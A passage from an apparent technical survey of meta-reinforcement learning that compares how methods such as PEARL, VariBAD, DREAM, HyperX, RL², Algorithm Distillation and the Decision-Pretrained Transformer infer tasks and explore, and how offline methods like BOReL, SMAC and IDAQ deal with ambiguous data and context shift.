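A rough calculation suggests why PEARL needed about five trajectories. The semicircular arc has radius 1 and length 3.14. With the smaller of the two goal radii, 0.2, a robot that visits one point on the arc learns whether the goal lies within 0.2 on either side, so each visit checks about 0.4 of the length. Eight well-spaced visits cover the whole arc, so an agent that makes one visit per episode should succeed in the fourth or fifth episode on average. Better inference would hardly help, so to be much faster, the agent has to search more of the arc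 in each episode.

Humplik and colleagues trained a belief-network agent that does this and compared it with PEARL's released code on the same problem. Their agent swept along as much of the arc as it could in each episode and searched the rest in the next, while PEARL tried a single point per episode until it hit the goal. The belief agent adapted much faster. It had the advantage of learning from the true goal positions in meta-training, but the calculation above would hold even for a posterior-sampling agent with perfect beliefs.

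The gap also appears under dense reward. Zintgraf and colleagues measured returns episode by episode on four locomotion problems: the cheetah and the ant with unknown directions, the cheetah with an unknown speed, and the walker with altered physics. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, with returns close to those of a policy that was given the task description. PEARL did well only from the third episode on. When the cheetah's task was to run left, PEARL could spend the first two episodes running right, because it does not draw a new z until an episode ends. Part of the difference arises because PEARL was not designed to maximize return in the first episode. Almost any movement in these problems also produces an informative reward, so they test how fast an agent uses evidence more than how well it searches for evidence.

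### Information that an informed agent would never collect

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) show in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that posterior sampling has a limitation that more training cannot remove. In one of their grid worlds, four coloured buses each lead to a different corner, and the destinations vary between tasks. A map elsewhere in the grid reveals all of them. An agent that already knows the destinations takes the right bus without reading the map. An agent using posterior sampling always acts as if it knew the task, so it never reads the map. Liu and colleagues calculated the return of an ideal posterior sampler, with the exact posterior and the best policy for every arrangement of buses, and found that it was still below optimal.

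RL² and VariBAD can in principle learn to read the map, since they train one policy on the return of the whole trial. Liu and colleagues argue that in practice they often fail because of a chicken-and-egg problem. Reading the map doesn't help until the agent knows how to use the information, and the agent can't learn to use it without reading the map often. Early in training, going to the map takes time and has no benefit, so the agent learns to avoid it.

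Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle by training separate policies for exploration and exploitation. Each training task has an identification number μ. An encoder f turns μ into an embedding, and the exploitation policy learns to solve the task with that embedding as input, so it doesn't depend on exploration at all. A penalty on the information in the embedding removes whatever the exploitation policy can do without. The exploration policy, which has no access to μ, then learns to gather experience from which a decoder g can recover the embedding. Its reward at each step is the reduction in the decoder's squared error:

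‖f(μ) − g(τₜ)‖² − ‖f(μ) − g(τₜ₊₁)‖² − c

where τₜ is the trajectory up to step t and c is a small cost per step. If reading the map cuts the error from 4 to 0, that step earns 4 − c. When one adds up the rewards of an episode, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving the initial error minus the final error minus the cost of the steps. The explorer therefore does best by ending with a good estimate quickly. In a new task, the exploitation policy receives the decoder's estimate in place of f(μ).

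In a simplified problem where one exploratory action reveals the task, Liu and colleagues proved that DREAM learns to take that action with far fewer samples than RL². The ratio between their sample requirements grows exponentially with the length of the exploration episode. In the grid world, DREAM learned to read the map, and when there was no map, it rode each coloured bus to see where it went. Two recurrent agents that learned exploration and exploitation together, E-RL² and IMPORT, did no better than an agent that skipped exploration, and VariBAD slowly reached the same level. When the grid also contained useless buses, DREAM ignored them, but a version of DREAM without the information penalty wasted its exploration on them.

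DREAM was also the only method to solve a three-dimensional problem in which the agent must walk around a barrier and read a sign to learn which colour of object to collect. The other methods stayed away from all the objects, because collecting the wrong one loses a point. But that problem has only three tasks, and a cooking problem that tested generalization held out only one of 64 arrangements of ingredients. The experiments are therefore good evidence that DREAM learns to look for the right information, but weaker evidence that this skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Every agent also had an exploration episode in which rewards did not count. When rewards during exploration do count, an agent that ignores the reward it loses by exploring may explore too much.

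### Rewarding surprise that the task explains

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MetaCURE*, also train a separate exploration policy, but they measure information through predictions. One network predicts the next state and reward from the identity of the task, κ. Another has to make do with the context c. The exploration bonus is the difference between their log-probabilities for what actually happened:

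log p(r, s′ | κ, s, a) − log p(r, s′ | c, a)

The sum of these bonuses, averaged over tasks and outcomes, equals the information the trajectory contains about the task, up to a constant that the policy cannot affect.

Suppose the robot has searched three of the semicircle's ten intervals without finding the goal and now enters a fourth. The network that is given the task predicts the outcome with certainty, so its log-probability is 0. The other network assigns a probability of 1/7 to the goal being there. The bonus is therefore ln 7, or 1.95, if the robot finds the goal and ln(7/6), or 0.15, if it doesn't. The average bonus is 0.41, compared with 0 for returning to an interval the robot has already searched. In practice, MetaCURE replaces the log-probabilities with squared prediction errors.

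Subtracting one error from the other keeps the agent from seeking out noise. In a navigation problem, Zhang and colleagues added a region where one of the robot's observations was random. Late in training, the informed network's error there averaged 1.31, but the bonus averaged only −0.006, because knowing the task does not help to predict noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone could have stayed there indefinitely. Early in training, however, the informed network learned about three times as fast as the other, so the bonus mostly reflected the other network's errors and drew the agent to any unfamiliar place.

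MetaCURE's exploration policy also receives some of the task's ordinary reward, and its exploitation policy uses a sample of z, as PEARL's does. On six simulated control problems with short adaptation phases, MetaCURE clearly outperformed PEARL, VariBAD, RL² and several other methods. In one of these problems, a walker has to find an unknown target speed. MetaCURE tried the possible speeds in the first episode and held the right one in the second, while PEARL stayed near one speed per episode. Removing the bonus caused a large drop in MetaCURE's performance.

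MetaCURE rewards anything that helps identify the task. In Liu and colleagues' grid, the destinations of the useless buses also differ between tasks, so MetaCURE would presumably reward riding them. DREAM's penalty is meant to prevent this. *Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and He, 2020) also separates an explorer from an actor, but its explorer still begins by sampling a hypothesis about the task.

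### Exploring during meta-training

An agent can only learn a good search strategy if it tries one during meta-training. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* treats finding such a strategy during meta-training as a separate problem, called meta-exploration. It proposes HyperX, which keeps VariBAD's encoder, decoder and single policy, and adds two bonuses to the reward.

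One bonus rewards novel hyper-states, which are new combinations of state and belief. Two networks take the hyper-state as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on hyper-states the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs, which is small for familiar combinations and large for new ones. Being in the same place with a different belief counts as new, so the agent has a reason to try different ways of searching.

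Early in meta-training, however, the beliefs are uninformative because the encoder has not yet learned to infer anything. HyperX therefore adds a bonus equal to the decoder's error in predicting the latest reward and state. This bonus sends the agent to places where the encoder and decoder need more data. The weights of both bonuses shrink during meta-training, so that the final policy is optimized only for the task's own reward.

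A version of the cheetah problem shows why both are needed. The cheetah must run either forward or backward, but the reward is informative only when it is more than 5 units from its starting point. The best strategy is to run past the boundary on one side, read the reward there and turn around if the direction was wrong, all within 200 steps.

| Agent | Exploration bonus | Average return |
|---|---|---|
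| VariBAD | None | −1.1 |
| Policy given the exact belief | None | −3.0 |
| Policy given the exact belief | New states | 639 |
| Policy given the exact belief | New hyper-states | 824 |
| HyperX | Decoder error only | −0.7 |
| HyperX | New hyper-states only | 462 |
| HyperX | Both | 820 |
| VariBAD | MetaCURE's bonus | −0.3 |
| VariBAD | MetaCURE's bonus and new hyper-states | 811 |

The policy with the exact belief failed without a bonus, so inference is not the difficulty here. A bonus for new states gets the cheetah across the boundary, but if it has gone the wrong way, it earns no bonus for going back over familiar ground. Some of these agents turned around and then stopped in the middle. With a bonus for new hyper-states, the same ground counts as new once the belief has changed. MetaCURE's bonus failed on its own because crossing the boundary reveals everything about the task, so nothing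 after that earns a bonus. This did not test the full MetaCURE method, which has a separate policy for exploiting what the explorer finds.

HyperX also learned to accept short-term penalties. In a problem called Treasure Mountain, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle, and the agent can see it only from a mountain in the middle, where every step carries an extra penalty. VariBAD, RL² and the method of Humplik and colleagues all learned to walk around the circle until they reached the treasure. In all ten training runs, HyperX learned to climb the mountain first, which earns more reward on average. With the decoder-error bonus alone, it did so in seven runs, and with the hyper-state bonus alone, it learned to walk around the circle.

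### Dense reward in meta-training

PEARL, like MAESN, had dense reward in meta-training, so its semicircle result is a limited test of sparse reward. A dense reward based on distance gives the agent its distance from the goal at every step, and a few such distances are enough to locate the goal. The experiment shows that an agent that has already learned to reach points on the arc can search for a new goal with sparse reward. It does not test whether PEARL could have learned to do so without dense reward, as it would have to when nobody can write a dense reward for the training tasks.

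PEARL did poorly when Zhang and colleagues removed the dense reward from meta-training. But they also shortened adaptation, which hurts an agent like PEARL that tries one possibility per episode, so the result does not isolate the effect of the reward. Other methods do learn from sparse reward, often with some other form of help. Humplik and colleagues gave their agent the goal positions as labels, and MetaCURE used the identity of each training task. VariBAD and HyperX had neither, and both solved the semicircle task in episodes of 100 steps instead of the usual 20, which gave them more time to find the goal.

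How much sparse reward hinders learning depends on the task. On a Meta-World problem in which a robot arm must reach an unknown point, VariBAD succeeded in 100% of first episodes without any bonus or dense reward. MetaCURE's reported success rate was 46% after ten episodes. Picking up an object and placing it at an unknown point was much harder. With dense reward in meta-training, VariBAD succeeded 29% of the time and HyperX 43%. With sparse reward, each succeeded 2% of the time, and only one of 20 training runs learned anything. The short episodes, of 150 steps, may partly explain these failures, but HyperX's bonuses did not make up for the missing dense reward on this task.

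## Can a sequence model infer the task without a separate encoder?

PEARL, VariBAD and HyperX each have a component that estimates the task. RL² has only a recurrent network, which Duan and colleagues trained solely to maximise the return over a whole trial. This training can still produce task inference, because different tasks require different behaviour and the agent can only tell them apart from its history.

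Duan and colleagues tested how close RL² comes to optimal play on multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems without states. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. Bandits allow this comparison because the Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal strategy when the agent plays forever and discounts later rewards. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² earned 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for an approximate Gittins index and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the approximate index.

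They then trained the same network by supervised learning to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, and it matched that strategy. So the network could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning. The later transformer methods below mostly replace reinforcement learning on the sequence model with some form of imitation.

### Why training on an average produces Bayesian updates

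Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a network with memory should end up tracking a belief that nobody asked it to compute. They start with prediction. Let w be the hidden task, τ a sequence of observations, and ℓ(π; τ) the loss of a strategy π on that sequence. Meta-training minimizes the average loss over tasks and sequences:

Σ_w p(w) Σ_τ P(τ | w) ℓ(π; τ) = Σ_τ P(τ) ℓ(π; τ)

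The two sides are equal because the loss doesn't depend on w, so the sum over tasks only affects how often each sequence occurs. If the loss is −log π(τ), the best strategy assigns each sequence its overall probability P(τ). Its prediction at each step is then

π(xₜ | past) = Σ_w p(w | past) · P(xₜ | w, past)

The first factor in the sum is the posterior over tasks.

Suppose the tasks are coins, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a coin has shown three heads in four tosses. The posterior prediction for another head is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. A network trained without being given any coin's bias should still predict 2/3, because among all the training coins with that record, two thirds of the next tosses are heads. It only has to store the number of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on such sequences and plotted its memory states, which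 formed a lattice much like the one the two counts would produce.

The argument extends to agents. Training a network to maximize return leads towards the Bayes-optimal policy, as in RL², while training it to predict what an expert who knows the task would do leads towards Thompson sampling. In the second method, the agent's own policy must choose the actions in the history, because an expert's actions would reveal information about the task.

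All of this assumes that training finds the best strategy and that the network can represent it. The theory also does not determine how the network behaves on histories unlike those in training, particularly longer ones.

### Looking for the belief in memory

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 problems with exact solutions. Ten were prediction problems and four were two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. After training, the recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions.

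To compare the internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the exact agent's state, such as the number of successes and failures on each arm. The exact agent produced the right outputs with almost no error when started from the translated state. Translation in the other direction was less accurate. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but they may leave the network's memory in different states, and no function can map the exact agent's single state to both. The memory therefore seems to contain the belief plus some history that the agent doesn't need.

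When comparing states in the bandit problems, Mikulik and colleagues could also recover the exact agent's state fairly well from *untrained* networks. They suspect that a large random recurrent network gives almost every history its own memory state, so a flexible translator can extract anything that depends on the history. Being able to read a belief out of memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses one. The match in outputs and behaviour is better evidence, though it comes from problems where a few numbers summarize everything the agent needs.

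In harder problems, training may not reach the optimum. RL² only came close to Bayes-optimal search in Zintgraf and colleagues' small grid, and similar recurrent agents did not learn to read the map in Liu and colleagues' bus problem.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, train a transformer to imitate the learning process of other agents. They first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and save its complete learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. The transformer then learns to predict each action from what came before, by minimizing

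−Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | history up to t − 1, oₜ)

where n runs over the training tasks and oₜ is the current observation. The context contains observations, actions and rewards from several episodes.

Because the source algorithm improves over its history, the transformer must infer how good the recent behaviour was and what a slightly better version would do. In a new task, it fills the context with its own attempts and keeps improving on them without changing its weights, which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

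The simplest navigation problem, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. A harder version hides a key and a door, which makes 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. Algorithm Distillation matched RL²'s final performance on these grid problems and came within 13% of RL²'s performance in a three-dimensional water maze. RL² had trained for a billion steps in the environments, while Algorithm Distillation's transformer trained only on stored data.

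A transformer trained on expert trajectories alone mostly failed to explore or improve, so the training data has to show learning in progress. Improvement also depended on context length. It began to appear when the context covered roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. That is practical when an episode lasts 20 or 50 steps, but the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the context length, and Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the method's main limitation.

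Another comparison with RL² used a ten-armed bandit in which the odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones during training and the even-numbered arms were usually the good ones in the test. Algorithm Distillation coped with the reversal better than RL². This makes sense because RL² learns the training distribution as its prior, and an agent with that prior is right to favour odd arms. Algorithm Distillation's transformer had instead copied UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that starts without favouring any arm. So imitating a general-purpose learner makes an agent somewhat slower on familiar tasks but somewhat more robust on unfamiliar ones.

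The transformer never maximizes return itself, but the source algorithms need reward to learn, and the transformer needs it in the context to tell good attempts from bad ones. The data also takes a lot of compute to produce. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that collecting enough learning histories can require training thousands of separate agents.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

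An agent that copies a slow learner will tend to improve gradually even when it already has enough evidence to identify the task. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead train a transformer to predict the best action directly. Each training example contains a context D of transitions from one task, a separate query state s, and the action a* that an optimal policy for that task would take in s. The loss is −log M(a* | s, D), where M is the transformer's output. The transitions include rewards and can come from random behaviour, a learning algorithm or an expert.

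In a new task, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) starts with an empty context, samples actions from its predictions, and adds the results to the context after each episode. If it gets a fixed dataset instead, it takes the most probable action.

DPT has no training signal for exploration, yet it explores. With little evidence, many tasks fit the context, and the best prediction spreads its probability over the best actions for all of them:

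M(a | s, D) = Σ_w p(w | D) · π*(a | s, w)

where π* is the optimal policy for task w. Sampling an action from this mixture is the same as drawing a task from the belief and taking its best action. In a bandit, that is Thompson sampling.

In a problem with several steps, an agent that resamples its guess about the task at every step will dither in the middle of a corridor if the goal is equally likely to be at either end. For their proof, Lee and colleagues therefore let the transformer also condition on the states and actions so far in the current episode, and train it on sequences in which all those actions are optimal for the same task. After a first step to the left, the only task consistent with the sequence has its goal on the left, so the agent keeps going left. With this change, they prove that DPT's trajectories have exactly the same distribution as those of posterior sampling.

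The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution perfectly and that the training data covers every relevant case. It also requires that whoever collected the context chose actions using only the observed history and not the identity of the task. This is the condition under which the policy cancels out of the posterior formula, and it has a similar consequence here: two data-collecting policies that meet it and cover the same cases lead to the same trained model. Expert demonstrations violate it. For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the theorem implies that the total reward DPT loses over K episodes, compared with the optimal policy, grows at most like

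C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the most by which any test task can be commoner in testing than in training. Since the loss grows with √K, the average loss per episode shrinks. Lee and colleagues' experiments on multi-step problems used the simpler version without the extra conditioning, so there the theorem is a guide and not a guarantee.

On 20 held-out goals in a 10-by-10 Dark Room, DPT achieved a return of 61.5 when given datasets of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1. When it collected its own data, it solved tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher return than RL², although RL² was trained to adapt in only four episodes and DPT had 40.

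The fairest comparison with Algorithm Distillation trained DPT to predict the actions of agents that had learned each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning, instead of the optimal actions. Both transformers then learned from the same data, and DPT still did better. For these tasks, predicting what an agent does after learning seems to work better than predicting its next action during learning. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of a broader scheme, in which the action labels may also be estimates from a finished trajectory. There, the behaviour the transformer learns does depend on how the context was collected.

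DPT also inherits the weakness of posterior sampling. Its labels show what an informed agent would do, and in the bus problem an informed agent never visits the map, so no label would train DPT to go there. Algorithm Distillation would probably have the same problem, because each source agent practises on one fixed arrangement of buses and can learn the right bus without the map.

### Larger agents, and an encoder again

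Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line of memory-based meta-learners from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which they treat as an example of a large-scale generalist agent. They credit its scale partly to distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of an already trained network, and partly to an automated curriculum, which selects training tasks as the agent improves. Adaptive Agent is still a meta-reinforcement learning agent, so its meta-training depends on cumulative reward. Hoppmann and Scholz also observe that large foundation models increasingly show abilities that researchers used to obtain through purpose-built meta-training, and that without precise measures it is hard to say whether these abilities count as meta-learning.

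Some of the newest work adds a task encoder back to the transformer. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from past states, past actions and the return still to be earned. Its system, CoTA-DT, adds a small recurrent encoder that turns the last 20 transitions, including rewards, into a task embedding z of 64 numbers.

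Four training signals shape the embedding z. The first pulls together embeddings of nearby segments of a trajectory and pushes apart embeddings of different tasks. The second aligns each task's average embedding with a written description of the task. The third trains z to help predict the next reward and state, and the fourth trains it to help predict the remaining return. The policy runs on a language model with about a billion frozen parameters and a trainable adapter of 0.85 million parameters.

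In a new task, CoTA-DT first searches for a z that matches the written description. Once it has 20 transitions, it recomputes z from experience. The table shows average returns on held-out tasks when the agent gets no example trajectories (higher is better). Meta-DT has a trajectory encoder but doesn't use text, while the Text-to-Decision Agent conditions on text.

| Problem | Meta-DT | Text-to-Decision Agent | CoTA-DT | CoTA-DT without text alignment |
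|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | −12.2 | −8.7 | −7.9 | −12.3 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −99.7 | −90.7 | −76.5 | −110.8 |
| Ant, direction | 411.0 | 955.0 | 981.3 | 794.2 |
| Meta-World | 994.2 | 1103.5 | 1292.5 | 868.0 |

CoTA-DT is the best system on all four problems, but much of its success comes from the task description rather than inference from experience. The point robot's description gives the goal's coordinates, and the cheetah's gives the target speed. A point-robot episode lasts only 20 steps, so z keeps its text-derived value throughout. Without text alignment, CoTA-DT does no better than Meta-DT on three of the four problems. Adding an irrelevant remark about the weather to the description lowered the point robot's return from −7.9 to −11.5, close to the result of Meta-DT, which gets no description, although Zhao and colleagues call the system robust to wording.

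When Zhao and colleagues replaced the language model with a 0.6-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch, and used a separate pretrained text encoder, the return on Meta-World fell only to 1218.2, still above that of the Text-to-Decision Agent. Removing the reward and state predictions lowered the return more, to 947.3. At least on these problems, what z is trained to represent matters more than the size of the model that takes it as input.

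### Is an explicit estimate worth having?

| Method | Context in a new task | Where training uses reward |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | The current trial's states, actions, rewards and episode endings | As the objective, summed over the trial |
| Algorithm Distillation | Several episodes of observations, actions and rewards | To train the source agents, and in the context |
| DPT | A set of transitions with rewards | To obtain the action labels, and in the context |
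| CoTA-DT | A task description, then recent transitions with rewards | In the encoder's input and targets, and in the return given to the policy |

Algorithm Distillation and DPT both train entirely on stored data without a separate encoder. This considerably weakens a traditional argument for separate encoders, which is that they allow training on old data, as in PEARL. A supervised loss lets both methods train this way, but it requires a large collection of learning histories or good action labels for every training task.

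An explicit estimate is easier to inspect, though how much easier depends on how it was trained. Humplik and colleagues' belief network outputs probabilities for named facts, such as where the goal is, which anyone can check. PEARL's z is a vector that researchers have to interpret afterwards, somewhat like the memory of RL². But z is small and easy to locate, and its variance gives some indication of the agent's uncertainty. Being able to inspect the estimate may matter more as models grow. Ortega and colleagues argue that a learner with limited memory can start to meta-learn spontaneously from a single long stream of data, and that its designers then cannot easily control what it learns.

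In direct comparisons, the encoder has a modest advantage. VariBAD and RL² both adapted within the first episode in Zintgraf and colleagues' locomotion problems. Zhao and colleagues compared Meta-DT with Prompt-DT, which has no task encoder and instead puts snippets of trajectories in the transformer's context. Given a few example trajectories, Meta-DT scored higher on all four problems. On Meta-World, for example, it scored 1083.4 against 972.8, with a smaller gap of 534.2 against 509.0 on the ant. The two systems also differ in their training losses, so the encoder may not explain all of Meta-DT's advantage.

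The argument for leaving out a separate encoder is mostly that it adds assumptions. A Gaussian z may not fit the agent's belief about the task, and an encoder trained on prediction may store details that don't affect the best action. A sequence model trained on actions or return avoids both problems if it has enough data and a long enough context. An encoder seems most useful when data or context is limited, or when the designer wants to incorporate extra information about the tasks, such as labels or descriptions.

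Neither choice removes the need for reward. Dong, He and colleagues write in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) that, as far as they know, every earlier in-context reinforcement learning method assumed an explicit reward or goal signal in pretraining. Their method replaces the rewards in the context with preferences between actions or trajectories.

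## When does an encoder identify the wrong task?

The policy that gathered the evidence cancels out of the posterior formula only if it had no access to the task. This condition often fails in offline meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from stored data and does not interact with the training tasks. The data for each task usually come from a behaviour policy trained on that task alone, so an encoder can learn to tell tasks apart by recognizing the policy and ignore the reward.

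### Two goals and a misleading cue

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. In task L the left end gives a reward of 1, in task R the right end does, and everywhere else the reward is 0. The dataset for L contains only walks to the left end, and the dataset for R only walks to the right end. An encoder that has to tell the datasets apart can do so perfectly from the robot's position alone. The rewards don't help, because every walk in both datasets ends with a reward of 1.

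Now the trained agent meets task R and walks left first. It gets no reward, so the correct posterior gives R a probability of 1. But the context contains positions on the left, which in training always meant L, so the encoder outputs L and the policy goes left again. Training never penalized this mistake because no stored walk reached the left end without finding a reward there, and more data from the same two policies would not change that.

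An encoder trained by prediction, like VariBAD's, can fail in a different way. A single reward function that gives a reward of 1 at both ends predicts every stored reward correctly, so the decoder can predict rewards without z, and the KL penalty penalizes any information the encoder puts in z.

### MDP ambiguity and reward relabelling

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this problem MDP ambiguity. Data are ambiguous if a single MDP, run with two different policies, could have produced the datasets of two different tasks. In the corridor, that MDP is the one with rewards at both ends. They prove that the problem disappears if, for every pair of training tasks, the two datasets share a state and action where the tasks differ. In the corridor, a few L walks that reached the right end and found no reward would be enough.

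Dense rewards usually meet this condition. Two cheetahs with different target speeds pass through many of the same speeds, and their rewards differ at most of them. Sparse rewards often don't meet it, since each behaviour policy visits only its own goal. The same distinction applies to dynamics. A change to a walker's body affects almost every step, but if the task is to insert a peg into a hole whose position varies, the differences appear only around the holes.

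Dorfman and colleagues propose a general remedy called policy replaying, which collects data for each task using policies drawn at random from those trained on all the tasks. The data for every task then contains the same mixture of behaviour, so behaviour alone no longer reveals the task. Policy replaying requires further access to the training environments, so it can't be used once the dataset is fixed.

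Reward relabelling gets the same effect from stored data by replacing the rewards in one task's trajectory with those that another task's reward function would have given. In the corridor, a walk to the left end relabelled for R has a reward of 0 throughout and joins the dataset for R. Both datasets now contain walks to the left, which differ only in their rewards.

The method requires tasks that differ only in their rewards, since relabelling can't show where the robot would have moved under different dynamics. The reward functions of the training tasks must also be known, because the method must evaluate them on states from other tasks. Dorfman and colleagues consider this second requirement a mild assumption, because practitioners normally specify a task through its reward.

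Their system, BOReL, combines these remedies with a version of VariBAD that can learn from old data. For each problem, they trained a separate agent on each of 21 to 100 tasks and kept the complete training logs. In most problems, they joined two episodes into one trajectory and replaced one with a relabelled episode from another task. A training context could therefore contain a fruitless trip to another task's goal followed by a successful trip to the right one, roughly what an agent experiences when it searches for the goal.

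Results on seven problems matched the theory. In the four where the datasets were unlikely to overlap at the informative places, agents performed poorly without relabelling or replaying. In the other three, where the differences between tasks were dense, these remedies had little effect. On the semicircle problem, an agent trained without relabelling identified the first point it reached on the arc as the goal. With relabelling, the agent swept along the arc in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, even though the agents that collected the data had mostly learned to go directly to a known goal. It also outperformed PEARL, which had the advantage of training online.

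Relabelling does not make up for narrow data, however. On a version of the semicircle with an ant robot, the average return was 171.8 when the logged agents started from all over the area, but 99.2 when they always started from the same point. Adding CQL, a standard method for making offline learning more cautious, raised these figures only to 176.0 and 112.4. The logged agents also could not learn the ant task from sparse reward, so Dorfman and colleagues trained them with a dense reward based on the distance to the goal and put the sparse rewards into the data afterwards.

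### Context that the agent gathers itself

An encoder trained on unambiguous data can still fail in a new task, because its context then comes from the agent's own exploration, which may not resemble the training data. This mismatch is called context shift. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, give the example of a dataset recorded by a person operating a robot smoothly. The learned policy may jitter and can still explore, but the encoder was trained only on smooth movements. Relabelling rewards does not remove the mismatch, because the stored movements stay the same. PEARL limits the problem by taking its context from recently collected data, which an offline agent doesn't have.

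Pong and colleagues measured context shift on the ant-direction problem by giving one trained policy two kinds of context. With stored context, the ant ran in many directions, depending on the task, but with context it had gathered itself, it ran only up and to the left. Because the policy was the same, the difference must come from the embeddings.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculate how misleading stored data can be in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten actions, and in each task only one action gives a reward of 1. Each task's dataset comes from an expert and contains only the right action for that task, so every action in the combined data appears to give a reward of 1 every time. Based on this data, an agent should get a total reward of 10 over ten attempts in a new task. But it has to find the right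 action first, so the best total it can average is 5.5.

This example is also ambiguous in Dorfman and colleagues' sense. Ambiguity and context shift often occur together, but they are different problems. Ambiguity means that the stored data can't teach the encoder what distinguishes the tasks, and context shift means that the encoder later receives data unlike those it learned from. An evaluation with stored context hides both problems, because an encoder that relies on an ambiguous cue can appear to work very well as long as an expert supplies the context.

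### SMAC: practice with invented rewards

Pong and colleagues' method, SMAC, lets the agent practise in the environment after offline training, but without any reward signal. During the offline phase it trains a PEARL-style encoder together with a reward decoder like VariBAD's. In the practice phase it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a z from the prior and collect a trajectory with the policy.
2. Pick a training task at random and encode some of its stored data.
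3. Use the decoder to label the new trajectory with the rewards of that task.
4. Add the trajectory to the task's data and update the policy and critic.

The encoder and decoder stay fixed during practice, so the policy learns to act on the embeddings that the encoder produces from the agent's own trajectories, including unfamiliar ones. The decoder's z always comes from stored data, so the decoder faces no context shift and only has to generalize to new states and actions. SMAC is a kind of reward relabelling that replaces the known reward function with a learned one.

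Pong and colleagues tested SMAC on five locomotion problems and one in which a robot arm pushes buttons, opens drawers and moves objects. The data were deliberately poor. In the arm problem, a scripted policy chose a behaviour at random each time and achieved the rewarded one in only 46% of trajectories. Returns on new tasks rose during practice in all six problems, often to about the level of an agent that practised with true rewards. SMAC outperformed BOReL in all six and MACAW, an offline method based on MAML, in five. The comparison favours SMAC, because the other two methods cannot use unlabelled practice and were designed for much larger datasets. BOReL's original cheetah experiment used 400 million transitions, compared with 240,000 here.

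The decoder's reward labels were surprisingly inaccurate. Rewards in the arm problem are either −1 or 0, and the decoder's loss was about 0.2 on training tasks. If this is a mean squared error, a decoder that always predicted −0.5 would have scored 0.25. Pong and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters little because the agent is learning how to adapt to any task, and wrong labels still define a task it can practise on.

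Where the agent practises can matter more. In a harder version of the arm problem, with eight kinds of behaviour instead of three, practice improved results on new tasks only when it took place in the test environments, where it helped about as much as practice with true rewards. But SMAC needs an environment in which a half-trained agent can act safely, and it still needs rewards in the context when it adapts to a new task.

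### IDAQ: discarding unfamiliar context

Wang and colleagues' method, IDAQ, needs no practice phase. It leaves the trained encoder unchanged and gives it only episodes that resemble the training data. In a new task, the agent first runs several episodes with embeddings drawn from the prior. IDAQ gives each episode an uncertainty score, sets a threshold that only the lowest-scoring episodes meet, and uses those episodes as the context. The agent then continues by posterior sampling, adding an episode to the context only if it meets the threshold.

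Wang and colleagues tried three scores. The first is the error of a group of learned models in predicting the episode's rewards and states, and the second is how much those models' predictions differ. The third is the negative of the return, which assumes that a policy trained on good data gets a low return when it leaves the situations that data covers. The table gives results for three robot-arm problems as a fraction of an expert's return, and for a point robot as the return itself.

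| Problem | Prediction error | Model disagreement | Return | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Soccer | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Reach | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Point robot | −5.7 | −21.3 | −5.1 | −15.4 |

The ten-action example shows why disagreement between the models works badly. Every model learns that every action gives a reward of 1, so their predictions are identical and all the models are wrong.

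Across 50 sets of Meta-World tasks, IDAQ with the return score averaged 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the same encoder without the filter and 0.18 for MACAW. With expert context for the new task, the unfiltered encoder reached 0.67 and MACAW 0.68, so good filtering can replace an expert's data. BOReL averaged 0.04, but Wang and colleagues ran it without known reward functions, so it could not use relabelling. This shows how much BOReL depends on that information.

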